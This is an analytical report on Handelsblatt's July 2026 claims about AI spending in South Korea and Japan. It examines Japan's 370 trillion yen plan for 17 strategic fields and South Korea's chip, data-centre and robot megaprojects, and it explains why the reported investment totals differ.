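# Handelsblatt's July 2026 analysis of AI spending in South Korea and Japan

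## What Handelsblatt argued and the terms it rests on

Handelsblatt, a daily business newspaper from Düsseldorf, Germany, published an analysis in late July 2026 of what South Korea and Japan hope to gain from the very large sums they are committing to artificial intelligence. The occasion was a summit in San Francisco on 24 July, where President Lee Jae-myung brought the heads of leading AI developers together with South Korea's top business figures, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026). Around the summit, South Korean and US companies announced partnerships totaling $950 billion, according to Yi's *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (2026).

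### Five claims

The analysis comes apart into five claims, and each could be right or wrong without the others.

1. South Korea and Japan are putting about 7,300 trillion won into AI.
2. Japan is spreading its money widely, through a plan worth 370 trillion yen for 17 strategic industries.
3. South Korea, by contrast, puts its emphasis on AI models of its own.
4. Both countries want to become essential partners of the United States.
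5. Both want to offer the rest of Asia an alternative to American and Chinese AI.

Budgets and published strategies can largely settle the first three. The last two are about purposes, which are harder to establish, and a government can sincerely want something that its spending will never achieve.

The calculation behind Handelsblatt's total is not available, so anyone who wants to test it has to rebuild it from the two governments' own figures. Jung (2026), in *Japan's 100 trillion won bet on physical AI challenges Korea's bid*, converts 3,500 trillion won into about $2.3 trillion. At that rate, Handelsblatt's 7,300 trillion won is roughly $4.8 trillion (a trillion here is a thousand billion, or a "Billion" in German). Very little of this can be ordinary state spending on AI. South Korea's record AI budget for 2027 is 9.4 trillion won, according to the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in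 *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*, which is about one part in 780 of Handelsblatt's figure. Most of the money must therefore come from companies or from later years, and probably from both. Japan's plan runs to 2040 and counts private investment.

### Sovereign AI and its layers

Both governments describe much of this effort as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and control itself, in whole or in part. The qualifier "in part" matters because AI is a stack of separate industries, and almost no country owns all of them. When someone in Seoul asks a chatbot a question, the application sends it to a model, which runs on specialised chips in a data centre. A country can be strong in one of these layers and depend wholly on other countries for another.

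The model layer draws the most attention. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data to serve as a base for many applications. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its data well. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and adapt.

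The difference began to matter in practice for every foreign customer of an American AI company on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to immediately cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. 이 (2026), in *'AI 주권'시대...K-AI 생태계 구축 전략 시급*, cited the order as a reason for South Korea to hurry to build its own AI ecosystem. Ministries and companies that had built their work on those models had no say in the order. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because users have a copy on their own machines. They still depend on someone else for the next version, though, and a model that is no longer updated soon loses its value because the field moves so fast.

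South Koreans were making the case for domestic models well before that order. The Diplomat (2025) traces the term "sovereign AI" in the country to the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when the internet company Naver and the electronics group LG released the language models HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE. Ha Jung-woo, who then led AI research at Naver, was an early advocate. He argued that a state could not entrust systems for diplomacy or defence to foreign firms. He also objected that early American models called the waters east of Korea the "Sea of Japan", where Koreans say "East Sea". This cultural argument looks weaker, because retraining an open-weight model on Korean material would fix much of the problem. The defence argument is harder to answer, but it applies to more than models. If a Korean model ran on American processors in an American company's data centre, the defence ministry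 would still depend on foreign firms.

The columnist 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 소버린AI는?*, an adjunct professor at Sejong University in Seoul, drew much the same conclusion from Japan's plan. He focused more on where the money flows than on how much there is, and told readers to judge sovereign AI by its supply chain before its models. If he is right, Handelsblatt's contrast between a Japan that invests broadly and a Korea that builds models may be a weaker guide to who ends up independent than it seems.

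The supply chain starts with chips, where two terms matter. The first is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of very short connections between them. This design makes the memory fast, which matters because a processor running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory again for every fragment of a word it produces. If a model serves a single user and has 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte and all used at every step, the processor has to read 100 gigabytes per fragment. Ordinary server memory delivers around half a terabyte a second, enough for five fragments, while the HBM on a recent high-end processor delivers around eight terabytes a second, enough for 80. Real services share each reading among many users, so the gap is less stark in practice, but memory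 speed remains one of the main limits.

The second term is foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, whose processors dominate AI, owns no chip factory. It sends its designs mostly to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the processors and joins them to the HBM.

The chips go into data centres, whose size the industry measures by electrical capacity. One gigawatt, a billion watts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

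Physical AI, which controls robots, vehicles and factory machines, is at the far end of the stack, next to ordinary software. Hyundai Motor Group, for instance, plans to bring its humanoid robot Atlas into American production sites in stages from 2028, according to Samil PwC's *AI는 보이는 것보다 크다* (2026). Japan's plan centres on physical AI, and President Lee names it as one of three pillars of South Korea's plan for chips, data centres and robots.

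### Who holds which layer

No one of the four countries in Handelsblatt's comparison is strong everywhere.

| Layer | United States | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Design of the leading AI processors (Nvidia); some HBM (Micron) | Its own processors, behind the best | Most of the world's HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung); a foundry business (Samsung) | Chipmaking machines and materials; a new foundry company (Rapidus) |
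| Data centres | The largest operators (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | Large domestic operators (Alibaba, Tencent) | Smaller operators with big plans | Smaller operators, with state support |
| Foundation models | The strongest, mostly closed | The strongest open-weight models | Naver, LG and others | Several domestic developers, behind the leaders |
| Applications and physical AI | Software with customers worldwide | Rapid spread through factories | Heavy consumer use; cars and humanoid robots | Industrial robots (Fanuc, Yaskawa) |

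The United States has the strongest position, with one well-known weakness. *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits US companies with the lead in innovation but calls the erosion of parts of the country's manufacturing a structural weakness. China is closer to the reverse, with enormous manufacturing capacity and a state that pushes AI into industry quickly. According to the university magazine NovAsia, gaps in semiconductor technology keep China from matching American computing power, so Beijing has turned to cheap, efficient designs spread quickly across its industrial base.

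South Korea's biggest advantage is memory chips. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, writing for the Asia Society, put its share of the world's HBM supply at roughly 90%. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* puts the country's chip exports at $173.4 billion for 2025, up 22% in a year and about a quarter of its total exports, but warns that the export numbers "now conceal more than they reveal". CSIS also says that only South Korea can supply AI memory at scale. That is a little too strong as a permanent description, because Micron, an American company, also makes HBM and has every reason to make more. But a new memory factory takes years to build, so for now American AI companies cannot do without Korean suppliers.

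South Korea also has assets further up the stack, though none gives it comparable leverage over others. RAND's *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* lists advanced models, companies and university laboratories among them. South Koreans also adopted AI early. In a survey cited by the Belfer Center (2025), 55% of them had used an AI application in the previous year, compared with 29% of Americans and 28% of Japanese. Those figures are old for this field and the gaps have probably narrowed, but they suggest that South Koreans are willing to try domestic AI products.

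Japan's role in AI is harder to define. Its companies make a large share of the world's industrial robots, as well as machines and chemicals that chip factories around the world rely on, but it has no equivalent of HBM that an AI company would name as its bottleneck. Japan trails in AI models, and its government has admitted this, according to *AI 뒤처졌다" 인정한 일본…소버린 AI 투자 규모 세계 2위* (김, 2026). Japan is responding by prioritizing manufacturing and robots while also funding Japanese models and computing power.

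The comparison omits Taiwan, which matters because neither South Korea nor Japan makes the leading AI processors in volume. Korean and Japanese AI services that use the best hardware rely on chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, whatever model they run.

### Two aims that pull against each other

A country becomes essential to the United States by fitting closely into American AI, making the memory for Nvidia's processors, hosting American companies' data centres and trying out their products. Lee made this kind of pitch in San Francisco, where Yi reports that he presented South Korea as a global test bed and production platform for AI. To offer an alternative to American AI, a country needs AI that works without the Americans. Lee has expressed that ambition too. Digi.no's *Sør-Korea lanserer storsatsing på KI* reported that when he announced the June plan, the goal was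 for South Korea to join the United States and China as a leading AI power. *Global Outlook*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), describes South Korea's policy as moving "in two opposing directions at the same time", and as more fascinating than foolish.

The two aims could support each other. Memory sales can fund domestic models, and a supplier that Washington cannot replace is in a better position to object when Washington restricts access to American models. But whatever bargaining power the two countries had did not prevent higher American tariffs. In the last week of July, days after the summit, the United States raised its tariffs on Japanese and South Korean goods to as much as 12.5%, according to the Direction générale du Trésor's *Veille économique et financière Japon & Corée du Sud* (2026), a bulletin of the French Treasury.

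Much depends on what "alternative" means. On a modest reading, a government in Southeast Asia buys a Korean or Japanese model, in its own language and on terms it likes, and runs it on Nvidia processors. That would free it from Chinese suppliers and American model companies, but American export rules would still apply to the hardware. Such an arrangement would fit the RAND paper, which treats South Korea's ties with Indonesia, Vietnam and other countries as an asset for American diplomacy and recommends joint steps to block Chinese AI firms. In that version, Korea's offer to Asia is part of the American one. There may well be customers for it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia whom Digi.no quotes, says buyers are growing less keen to depend too heavily on Chinese chips.

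Garcia-Herrero and Dutta come closer to the demanding reading in *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement*, where they argue that no country can rival the United States or China alone, so the others must cooperate. Chanlett-Avery and Lee describe middle powers being pushed to align with one ecosystem or the other, and they see South Korea as a possible bridge. An alternative in this sense would have to keep working when Washington or Beijing objected, and it would almost certainly need South Korea and Japan to pool their resources.

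It is doubtful that they would. Handelsblatt gives the two countries the same aims, and there has been some cooperation. Financial News' *Korean and Japanese Business Communities Issue Joint Statement* (2026) reports that in January 2026 business leaders from both countries called for an "economic community" to respond to the rivalry between the United States and China. But the statement came from trade groups, and neither government has to act on it. When Japan's plan came out in June, Jung presented it to Korean readers as a challenge to South Korea's bid for dominance in physical AI. If the two countries pursue the same aim as rivals, Asia might end up with two alternatives that are both too small to matter.

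The evidence therefore has to answer two questions. How much of what South Korea and Japan supply to the United States could they withhold in a way that would do it real harm? How much of what they offer the rest of Asia would keep running if the United States withheld its part?

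## Japan's 370 trillion yen plan for 17 strategic industries

On 24 June 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government published the estimate behind Handelsblatt's second claim. The government expects the state and private companies together to invest more than 370 trillion yen by fiscal 2040 in 62 products and technologies across 17 strategic fields. *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額*, a table from Japan's Cabinet Office, lists the sums. The cabinet repeated the total in its annual economic policy on 21 July, three days before the summit in San Francisco.

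### A forecast built from companies' plans

Working groups of academics, think-tank researchers and company representatives first wrote a roadmap for each product, covering subsidies, public purchases, infrastructure and foreign partners. Officials then assumed that the government would carry out the roadmaps, asked leading companies what they expected to invest, and added up the answers. They extrapolated from market growth where an industry had too many firms to ask or companies had no plans that far ahead. They also assumed a level of state support for each technology based on how close it is to mass production.

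The 370 trillion yen probably includes factories that companies would have built without the plan, but the table doesn't show how many. The total also leaves out some investment. The sums for data centres stop in 2035 and those for video games in 2033, and carriers for liquefied natural gas have no sum yet. *Japan to Expand ¥86 Trillion U.S. Investment into AI and Semiconductors* (Seo, 2026) describes Japan's promise to invest $550 billion in the United States. Most of that would be in addition to the 370 trillion yen, because the table mainly covers investment inside Japan.

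Japan's Cabinet Office's minutes of the June meeting, *経済財政諮問会議（令和８年第８回）・日本成長戦略会議（第５回）議事要旨* (2026), record that Kazuto Suzuki, a University of Tokyo professor who advises the government on the plan, welcomed the figure but warned that it must not take on a life of its own. Another figure from the plan had already been misreported. Jung had told Korean readers that Tokyo was putting close to 190 trillion won into films, games and comics. That amount, equal to 20 trillion yen, is the annual overseas sales the government wants the industry to reach by 2033.

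### The 17 fields

The totals below come from adding up the items in each field.

| Field | Trillion yen | Largest item |
|---|---|---|
| AI and semiconductors | 101.6 | Chips (68.0) |
| Drug discovery and advanced medicine | 64.1 | New medicines (23.4) |
| Digital technology and cybersecurity | 55.4 | Cloud, data centres and batteries (32.7) |
| Content | 33.7 | Video games (24.5) |
| Synthetic biology | 33.6 | Biological medicines (20.8) |
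| Information and communications | 28.8 | Next-generation wireless (20.5) |
| Energy security and green transformation | 28.8 | Hydrogen (6.2) |
| Aviation and space | 18.5 | Satellites (6.4) |
| Materials and critical minerals | 16.9 | Smelting, refining and sorting (6.3) |
| Quantum technology | 13.2 | Quantum computing (10.3) |
| Food technology | 9.7 | Plant factories (4.6) |
| Defence | 5.0 | Technology with civilian and military uses (4.3) |
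| Oceans | 3.3 | Marine drones and ocean monitoring (1.2 each) |
| Fusion energy | 3.1 | Fusion energy (3.1) |
| Disaster prevention | 2.6 | Disaster prevention technology (2.6) |
| Port logistics | 1.2 | Automated warehouses (0.6) |
| Shipbuilding | 1.1 | Next-generation ships (1.0) |

These add up to about 421 trillion yen. Biological medicines and low-carbon steel each appear in two fields, and counting them once lowers the total to about 396 trillion. Officials removed further overlaps, which they did not itemise, to reach "more than 370".

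Handelsblatt was right that Japan is spreading its money widely. AI and chips are the largest field but account for only about a quarter of the total, and the list also includes port cranes and land-based fish farms.

### How much of the plan is AI

If AI is defined narrowly, the plan has two AI items. One is physical AI, and the other is "vertical AI", meaning systems that combine data, a model and an application for one line of work, such as banking or drug discovery.

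| What counts as AI | Trillion yen | Share of the 396 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Physical AI and vertical AI | 33.6 | 8% |
| The above and chips | 101.6 | 26% |
| The above and cloud, data centres and batteries | 134.3 | 34% |
| The above and self-driving vehicles, data platforms and government digital systems | 150.8 | 38% |

The 34% figure is closest to how people usually count AI spending, because most of that money goes to chips and data centres. It is still a generous estimate, since the chip sum also covers sensors and simple car controllers, and the data centre sum includes vehicle batteries. More than 60% of the plan is not directly related to AI under any of these definitions, so reporting all 370 trillion yen as AI spending wrongly includes money for medicines, comics and hydrogen.

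Japan's Prime Minister's Office also blurs the distinction between AI and chip spending in a slide, *「日本列島を、強く豊かに。」*, that promises 80 trillion yen of investment in "physical AI and semiconductors". Chips make up 87% of that sum. Physical AI gets 10.5 trillion yen over 15 years, less than half of what the government expects companies and the state to invest in video games by 2033.

### What the state has committed

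The table combines public and private spending, so the split between taxpayers and companies has to be estimated. The evidence is best for AI and chips, because the state funds them largely through a special account, separate from the general budget. The budget summary *令和８年度 経済産業省関係予算のポイント（概要）* puts that support at 1.239 trillion yen for fiscal 2026, up from 332.8 billion the year before. Including the previous supplementary budget, it was about 1.5 trillion, according to the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025). The plan's 101.6 trillion yen for this field averages 6.8 trillion a year, so continued support of 1.5 trillion a year would cover a little over a fifth.

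A trial calculation that Takaichi presented in June gives another indication of the state's share. In it, the state spends about 10 trillion yen more every year, on top of money it finances separately, and public debt still falls relative to the economy. From fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2040, that would total 140 trillion yen. This total is not directly comparable with the 370 trillion yen, because part of the money would go to regional projects outside the 62 products and Takaichi said the amount was not a ceiling. The state might plausibly cover between a fifth and a third, and companies would have to find the rest, but that is a guess from two incomplete figures.

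To draw them in, the government is changing how it budgets. Japanese ministries have relied heavily on supplementary budgets, which parliament passes during the year and which companies cannot count on when they plan a factory. A new "Strong and Prosperous Japan" investment framework is meant to replace much of this with plans that cover several years. Ministries can ask for money under it without a ceiling. Japan's Cabinet Office's *Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform 2026* (2026) lists the tools:

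- funds that a ministry can draw on over several years, for which the government is relaxing a three-year limit
- contracts that bind the state beyond the current budget year
- state loans
- purchases of shares in companies

Fields that are especially important for economic security will get their own special account. The government will fund it with "bridging bonds", borrowing now against a source of revenue it has already identified. It has done this before for green investment, with bonds that will be repaid from future carbon pricing income. The government also wants to be an early customer, for instance for robots in disaster response and construction.

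Almost none of this is legally binding yet. *日本成長戦略* (2026), the final strategy of 21 July from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, leaves the support measures, including any tax relief, to later work on budgets, taxes and bills. The cabinet's budget rules of 30 July, in the Ministry of Finance's *令和９年度予算の概算要求に当たっての基本的な方針について* (2026), defer the decision on the special account to the budget negotiations. Parliament votes on spending each year, and companies made no commitment to the government by answering its survey.

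The first budget after the plan covers fiscal 2027, which starts in April. Ministries have submitted their requests, but the cabinet normally doesn't approve its draft until late December. The requests total a record 143 trillion yen, 16.8% more than a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Japan FY 2027 Budget Requests Hit Record 143 T. Yen* (2026). The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) asked for 7.8 trillion yen, including 2 trillion for AI, chips and robots, as Bloomberg reported in *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026).

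In August, before METI had finalized its request, Jiji Press's *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* put it at about 2.5 times the previous year's. That overstates the increase, because the request includes spending that METI used to seek in supplementary budgets. The request is 48% more than the 5.27 trillion yen METI received from the last regular and supplementary budgets combined. The 2 trillion yen for AI and chips would be roughly a third more than the previous year's 1.5 trillion. Both increases depend on the finance ministry's approval, and they are much smaller than a plan of 370 trillion yen might suggest.

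### Japan's own model and the "second in the world" claim

In its first AI Basic Plan, in December 2025, Japan's government judged that the country lagged behind the major economies, and even some smaller ones, in AI investment and development, and that the gap was growing, according to 김. It also found that neither households nor companies were using AI widely enough.

Its main response is a domestic foundation model. METI started the programme in June 2026, set aside 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for the first year, and plans to run it until fiscal 2030. The developers are the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public laboratory, and Noetra, a company with 44 corporate shareholders, including SoftBank, Sony, Honda and NEC. Having so many shareholders could help, because some of them own the factories whose data the model needs and could become its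 first customers, but it could also slow decisions.

The model is "multimodal", meaning it processes text, video, sound and sensor readings together. A robot needs this to see a part on a conveyor belt, work out how to pick it up, and detect when its grip slips. So Japan is not mainly trying to build a rival to ChatGPT, which would be difficult on $2.4 billion a year.

Noetra plans a computing system with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. That is about a tenth of the 260,000 older Blackwell processors that Nvidia promised South Korea in October 2025. The plan also leaves Japan dependent on American hardware, and the US government could withhold the processors for the next model.

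The government runs smaller AI programmes alongside the plan. METI gives companies computing time through one called GENIAC, and in June it chose 16 model projects for the fourth round. The Digital Agency has been testing a government AI system, Gennai, since May. About 100,000 civil servants can use it, and the agency wants to extend it to 180,000.

Japan has admitted that it is behind, yet the *State of AI Report 2026*, published by the investment firm Air Street Capital, ranks Japan's investment in sovereign AI second in the world. According to 김, the report lists $20.4 billion in announced sovereign AI projects for Japan, behind the United Arab Emirates with $33.5 billion. The ranking leaves out the United States and China.

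The report draws on a survey by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, which found 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries with published budgets of about $84 billion. Japan and the Emirates account for 64% of that money. A project with no published budget adds nothing to its country's total, and one large programme can move a country several places in the ranking. A country can therefore be second in announced public projects and still be well behind in models, companies and use. Japan's $20.4 billion is less than 1% of the $2.3 trillion at which Jung valued the whole 17-field plan, so very little of the plan is sovereign AI in a strict sense.

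### The bet on robots

The plan focuses on factories and robots because officials expect the basis of competition in AI to change. *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a briefing from Japan's Cabinet Office and METI to the working group on AI and chips in February, argues that AI developers have so far competed on "scale", by training on as much web data as possible. It expects them to compete increasingly on "integration", by making AI work in particular industries and physical workplaces. Anyone with enough computing power can train on web data, but records of how experienced workers run a production line are held inside companies, and Japan has many such records.

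Japan starts from a strong position in industrial robots, but that market is small. Japanese companies hold about 70% of world sales of industrial robots, which are worth around 0.8 trillion yen, and just over 10% of the 2.8 trillion yen market for service robots, according to the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026). Officials expect sales of AI robots to reach about 60 trillion yen in 2040 and want Japan to win more than 30% of them. That market would be 75 times as large as today's market for industrial robots, so Japan's lead in industrial robots is fairly weak evidence of who will lead in AI robots.

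Until now, robot makers have designed hardware and software closely together, which suits Japanese manufacturers. In the roadmap, officials expect the industry to move towards modules that customers can combine freely, with software taking a larger share of the value. That could hurt Japan. A factory in Osaka could buy a Japanese arm and run it with an American or Chinese model, so Japan would sell the motors and gears while foreign companies collected the data and most of the profit. This risk is the best argument for paying for a domestic model, but it also means the investment could fail even if Japanese robots sell well.

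Manufacturers will not build AI robots in large numbers until they see demand, and customers will not buy them while small production runs keep prices high. The government hopes to create that demand by buying robots itself and by supporting customers that commit to regular orders. METI's target is about 10 million AI robots in 18 fields, from manufacturing to nursing care, by 2040.

Officials estimate the wider economic effect of the 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI at 144.4 trillion yen. That estimate deserves little weight because they calculated it using the extra production that the investment is supposed to bring, which assumes that the investment succeeds.

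Vertical AI should bring returns sooner. Officials estimate that the world market will be worth 33 trillion yen in 2030, and they want Japanese companies to win at least 5 trillion of it. Their list of investments includes adapting open-weight models to particular industries, which is a sensible way to catch up. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so some of Japan's "domestic" AI may be built on Chinese models.

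### Chips and Rapidus

The largest sum in the plan, 68 trillion yen, goes to semiconductors. Japan's chip industry once had about half of the world market and now has less than 10%. It remains strong in chipmaking machines, materials, sensors and the older kinds of chips that control motors. Officials want sales of chips made in Japan to reach 15 trillion yen in 2030 and 40 trillion in 2040. They expect the world market to exceed 140 trillion yen by 2030, so meeting the 2030 target would give Japan a share of roughly 11%, only slightly more than it has now.

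The most ambitious part is Rapidus, a chip foundry that eight large Japanese firms founded in 2022. It is building a factory in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, to make two-nanometre chips, which are close to the most advanced in production anywhere. It relies on technology from IBM and aims to start mass production in 2027. The fiscal 2026 budget funds research on next-generation chips from the same special account as the AI models. However, the chip roadmap mentions Rapidus only briefly, for boosting Hokkaido's economy, and sets no separate sum for it.

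If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will be able to make advanced processors at home. It will still need chip designs, and the ones AI developers most want belong to Nvidia and a few other American firms. The roadmap describes Japan's shortage of chip designers as an urgent problem and lists weak demand from industries that use chips among the main risks. The government aims to create demand through physical AI, so the case for Rapidus depends partly on whether its bet on robots succeeds.

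### Debt, private money and 62 priorities

Japan is attempting this with a public debt of roughly twice its annual output. In December 2025, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party and Japan Innovation Party noted in *令和８年度予算編成大綱* that interest rates on ten-year government bonds had reached a level not seen for about 18 and a half years. 新家 (2026) warned in *【1分解説】戦略17分野の官民370兆円投資とは？* that if the investments disappoint, growth and tax revenue will not rise enough and only the deficit will grow.

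The government replies that debt can keep falling relative to GDP, which it has made its core fiscal target. The ratio falls when the economy's growth rate exceeds the average interest rate on the debt by enough to offset new borrowing. With debt at twice GDP, each percentage point of growth above that interest rate allows a deficit before interest of about 2% of GDP. An extra 10 trillion yen a year is around 1.6% of GDP, so growth would have to stay about 0.8 points further above the interest rate than otherwise. That is possible, but it gets harder as old low-interest bonds come due and the state replaces them at higher rates.

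Miku Hirano, who runs the AI company Cinnamon and sits on the growth strategy council, said the favourable projection depends most on faster growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers or machines cannot explain. It would have to rise from 0.5% a year, where it has been for over 20 years, to more than 1%. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, thought the projection too cautious because it left out recent advances in AI agents and programming. But Hirano had also said that AI raises productivity only once people use it at work, and Japan's low use of AI suggests that adoption is where the country has the most to do.

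Other advisers worried about relying on companies. Noriko Endo of Waseda University told the June meeting that the government cannot force private firms to invest in the fields it has chosen and should concentrate on better rules. Eiji Hashimoto, chairman of Nippon Steel, wanted the state to take the lead, at least at first, on projects too risky for companies. Takaichi answered that firms should be more willing to build if they know what support to expect over several years. The economist Toshihiro Nagahama feared that budget officials would undo this predictability by cutting requests out of habit, a warning he repeated in 永濱 (2026), *経済財政諮問会議（2026年6月24日）解説*. Takuji Aida, an economist at the bank Crédit Agricole, argued that the state could safely spend far more than an extra 10 trillion yen a year.

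The number of fields is harder to defend, given Japan's record with industrial policy. The columnist 안 recalls Elpida, a memory chip company formed in a state-led merger, which went bankrupt in 2012 with debts of 448 billion yen. Micron later bought it. Japan Display, another state-backed merger, has lost money for 11 years in a row. Nagahama, in a paper from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, also cites the losses of the state fund for exporting Japanese culture and asks for firm targets, a duty to repay subsidies when projects fail, and rules for when the state should pull out. Hirano, who had similar concerns, told the meeting that venture capital firms make money by dropping weak investments early, and that a plan with 62 priorities needs someone with the power to do the same.

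Officials answer that the 62 items form a portfolio. In *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料*, the Cabinet Office counts 37 that already earn money, 20 in demonstration and 5 in research. In its July strategy, the government promises regular reviews but rules out judging individual projects by short-term success or failure. That is fair to fusion energy, which cannot show results for many years, but officials can use the same rule to excuse any struggling programme. The reviews will take place under the growth strategy council, which the prime minister chairs, as Jiji Press noted in *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040*, so the people who launched a project would also have to decide whether it had failed.

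## South Korea's plan for chips, data centres and robots

South Korea's government chose three priorities, compared with Japan's 62. On 29 June 2026, five days after Tokyo published its estimate, President Lee Jae-myung announced "three megaprojects" in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI. The heads of Samsung Electronics and of SK Group, which controls the memory maker SK Hynix, joined him. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026) reports that Lee wanted to start building "an irreplaceable Republic of Korea". That fits Handelsblatt's claim that South Korea wants to become a partner the United States cannot do without, although Lee meant irreplaceable to the whole world.

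### Chips

Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won ($518 billion) on four memory factories in the southwest, two each, according to Kim's (2026) Associated Press report, *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*. Samsung prefers the city of Gwangju, where experts have suggested several plots, including a military air base that is due to move. Neither company gave a completion date. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said SK Hynix had needed nine years to establish its main cluster near Seoul. If the southwestern cluster takes as long, it will be ready around 2035.

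The government's promise to bring factories forward by up to 12 years seems to concern Yongin, near Seoul. Samil PwC's *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026) links the promise to Yongin, where SK Hynix now wants to finish its cluster 12 years early and Samsung seven years early. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) instead applies it to the new factories, which are at a different site. The government also wants to double the country's capacity for DRAM, the type of memory chip that goes into HBM, within five years. Most of that increase will have to come from Yongin and other existing sites.

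Under the plan, Samsung and SK Hynix would also invest a smaller sum, 81 trillion won, in HBM packaging (the stacking and joining of memory chips) in the central Chungcheong region. Another 30 trillion won over 15 years would fund new kinds of memory, chips that run AI inside devices, and military chips.

The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, warned that South Korea's share of the world DRAM market could fall from 61% to about 50% without faster expansion, according to Kiryanov (2026) in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*.

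### Data centres

SK, the energy group GS and Naver plan to spend about 550 trillion won on a first phase of data centres with a capacity of 8.4 gigawatts. SK would build 5 gigawatts, GS 2.4 at Donghae on the east coast, and Naver 1 in and around Sejong. SK would then expand to 15 gigawatts by 2035, bringing the three companies' total to 18.4. South Korea has 2.57 gigawatts of data centres today, mostly for ordinary servers and cloud services, so the plan would add about seven times the present capacity.

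The timing of the first phase is unclear. *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026) reports that the investment will run through 2029, while Samil PwC's project map shows the centres opening in stages from 2029. The slower schedule is more plausible, since the faster one would more than quadruple the country's capacity in about three years.

The first phase works out at about 65 trillion won, or $42 billion, per gigawatt. A price that high almost certainly includes the processors. The government wants the data centres to give priority to Korean AI chips, but unless those chips improve quickly, much of the money will go to Nvidia.

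### Robots

Physical AI has the plan's most ambitious targets but receives the least money. The government wants South Korea to lead the world in it by 2030 and to raise the country's share of humanoid robot production from 1% to 20%. China makes 86% of humanoid robots and the United States 4%, according to *超4755万亿韩元！韩国押注争夺AI产业主导权，全球AI基建竞赛将升级* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 第一财经.

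The government wants Korean companies to develop humanoids for ten industries and bring them to market in 2028. At Saemangeum, on the coast of North Jeolla Province, it plans a parts cluster and a "robot foundry", using investment from Hyundai Motor Group and others as seed money. It also wants a Korean foundation model for robots within three years. Like Japan, it would create early demand by buying domestic robots for schools, the armed forces and disaster response. The plan would put at least 1,000 specialised robots a year into factories, which is closer to a large trial than to mass production.

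The government gave no headline sum for this project. *“迄今为止最大胆举措”！李在明公布“三大超级项目”* (环球网, 2026) reported a related programme in which the state and companies would invest 20 trillion won in manufacturing AI by 2030. Japan's plan allots 10.5 trillion yen, or about 99 trillion won at Jung's exchange rate, to physical AI over 15 years. The yearly amounts are therefore not very far apart, even though robots are a much smaller part of South Korea's plan.

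### Why the published totals differ

Reported figures for the announcement range from $518 billion to more than 4,755 trillion won (about $3.1 trillion). Exchange rates explain a little of this difference. The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* (2026) converted the 800 trillion won for the southwest to $585 billion, while Kim gave $518 billion.

The figures differ mostly because the reports counted different things. Three more figures come from South China Morning Post's *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026), MLex's *South Korea's trillion-dollar AI bet raises questions over politics, not technology* and 박's *AI·반도체에 2500조… '대한민국 대도약' 시동* (2026). Where a report did not itemise its total, the table gives the combination that best fits it.

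| Total | What it includes | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 trillion won ($518 billion) | Four memory factories in the southwest | No end date | Kim |
| $576 billion | Probably those factories and HBM packaging (881 trillion won) | Not stated | South China Morning Post |
| 1,350 trillion won ($880 billion) | The four factories and the first phase of data centres | Ten years | Dina |
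| About 1,500 trillion won ($971 billion or $974 billion) | The above, HBM packaging and chip research, rounded up from 1,461 trillion | Mixed, from 2029 for data centres to 15 years for research | Bae, MLex |
| 1,558 trillion won | The presidential office's total, 97 trillion more than the itemised sums | Not stated | Theresia |
| About 2,500 trillion won | Probably all of SK's pledges and Samsung's southwestern factories | Not stated | 박 |
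| 4,755 trillion won | Everything Samsung and SK pledged to invest in South Korea, including some older plans | No common end date | 第一财经 |

The largest figure is the sum of 2,655 trillion won from Samsung and 2,100 trillion from SK. More than half of it, 2,630 trillion, is for the chip clusters around Seoul, which both companies were already building. About 170 trillion of Samsung's money is for other things, such as phone displays, batteries and ships. 第一财经 called the whole amount AI-related investment, which overstates how much of it is for AI.

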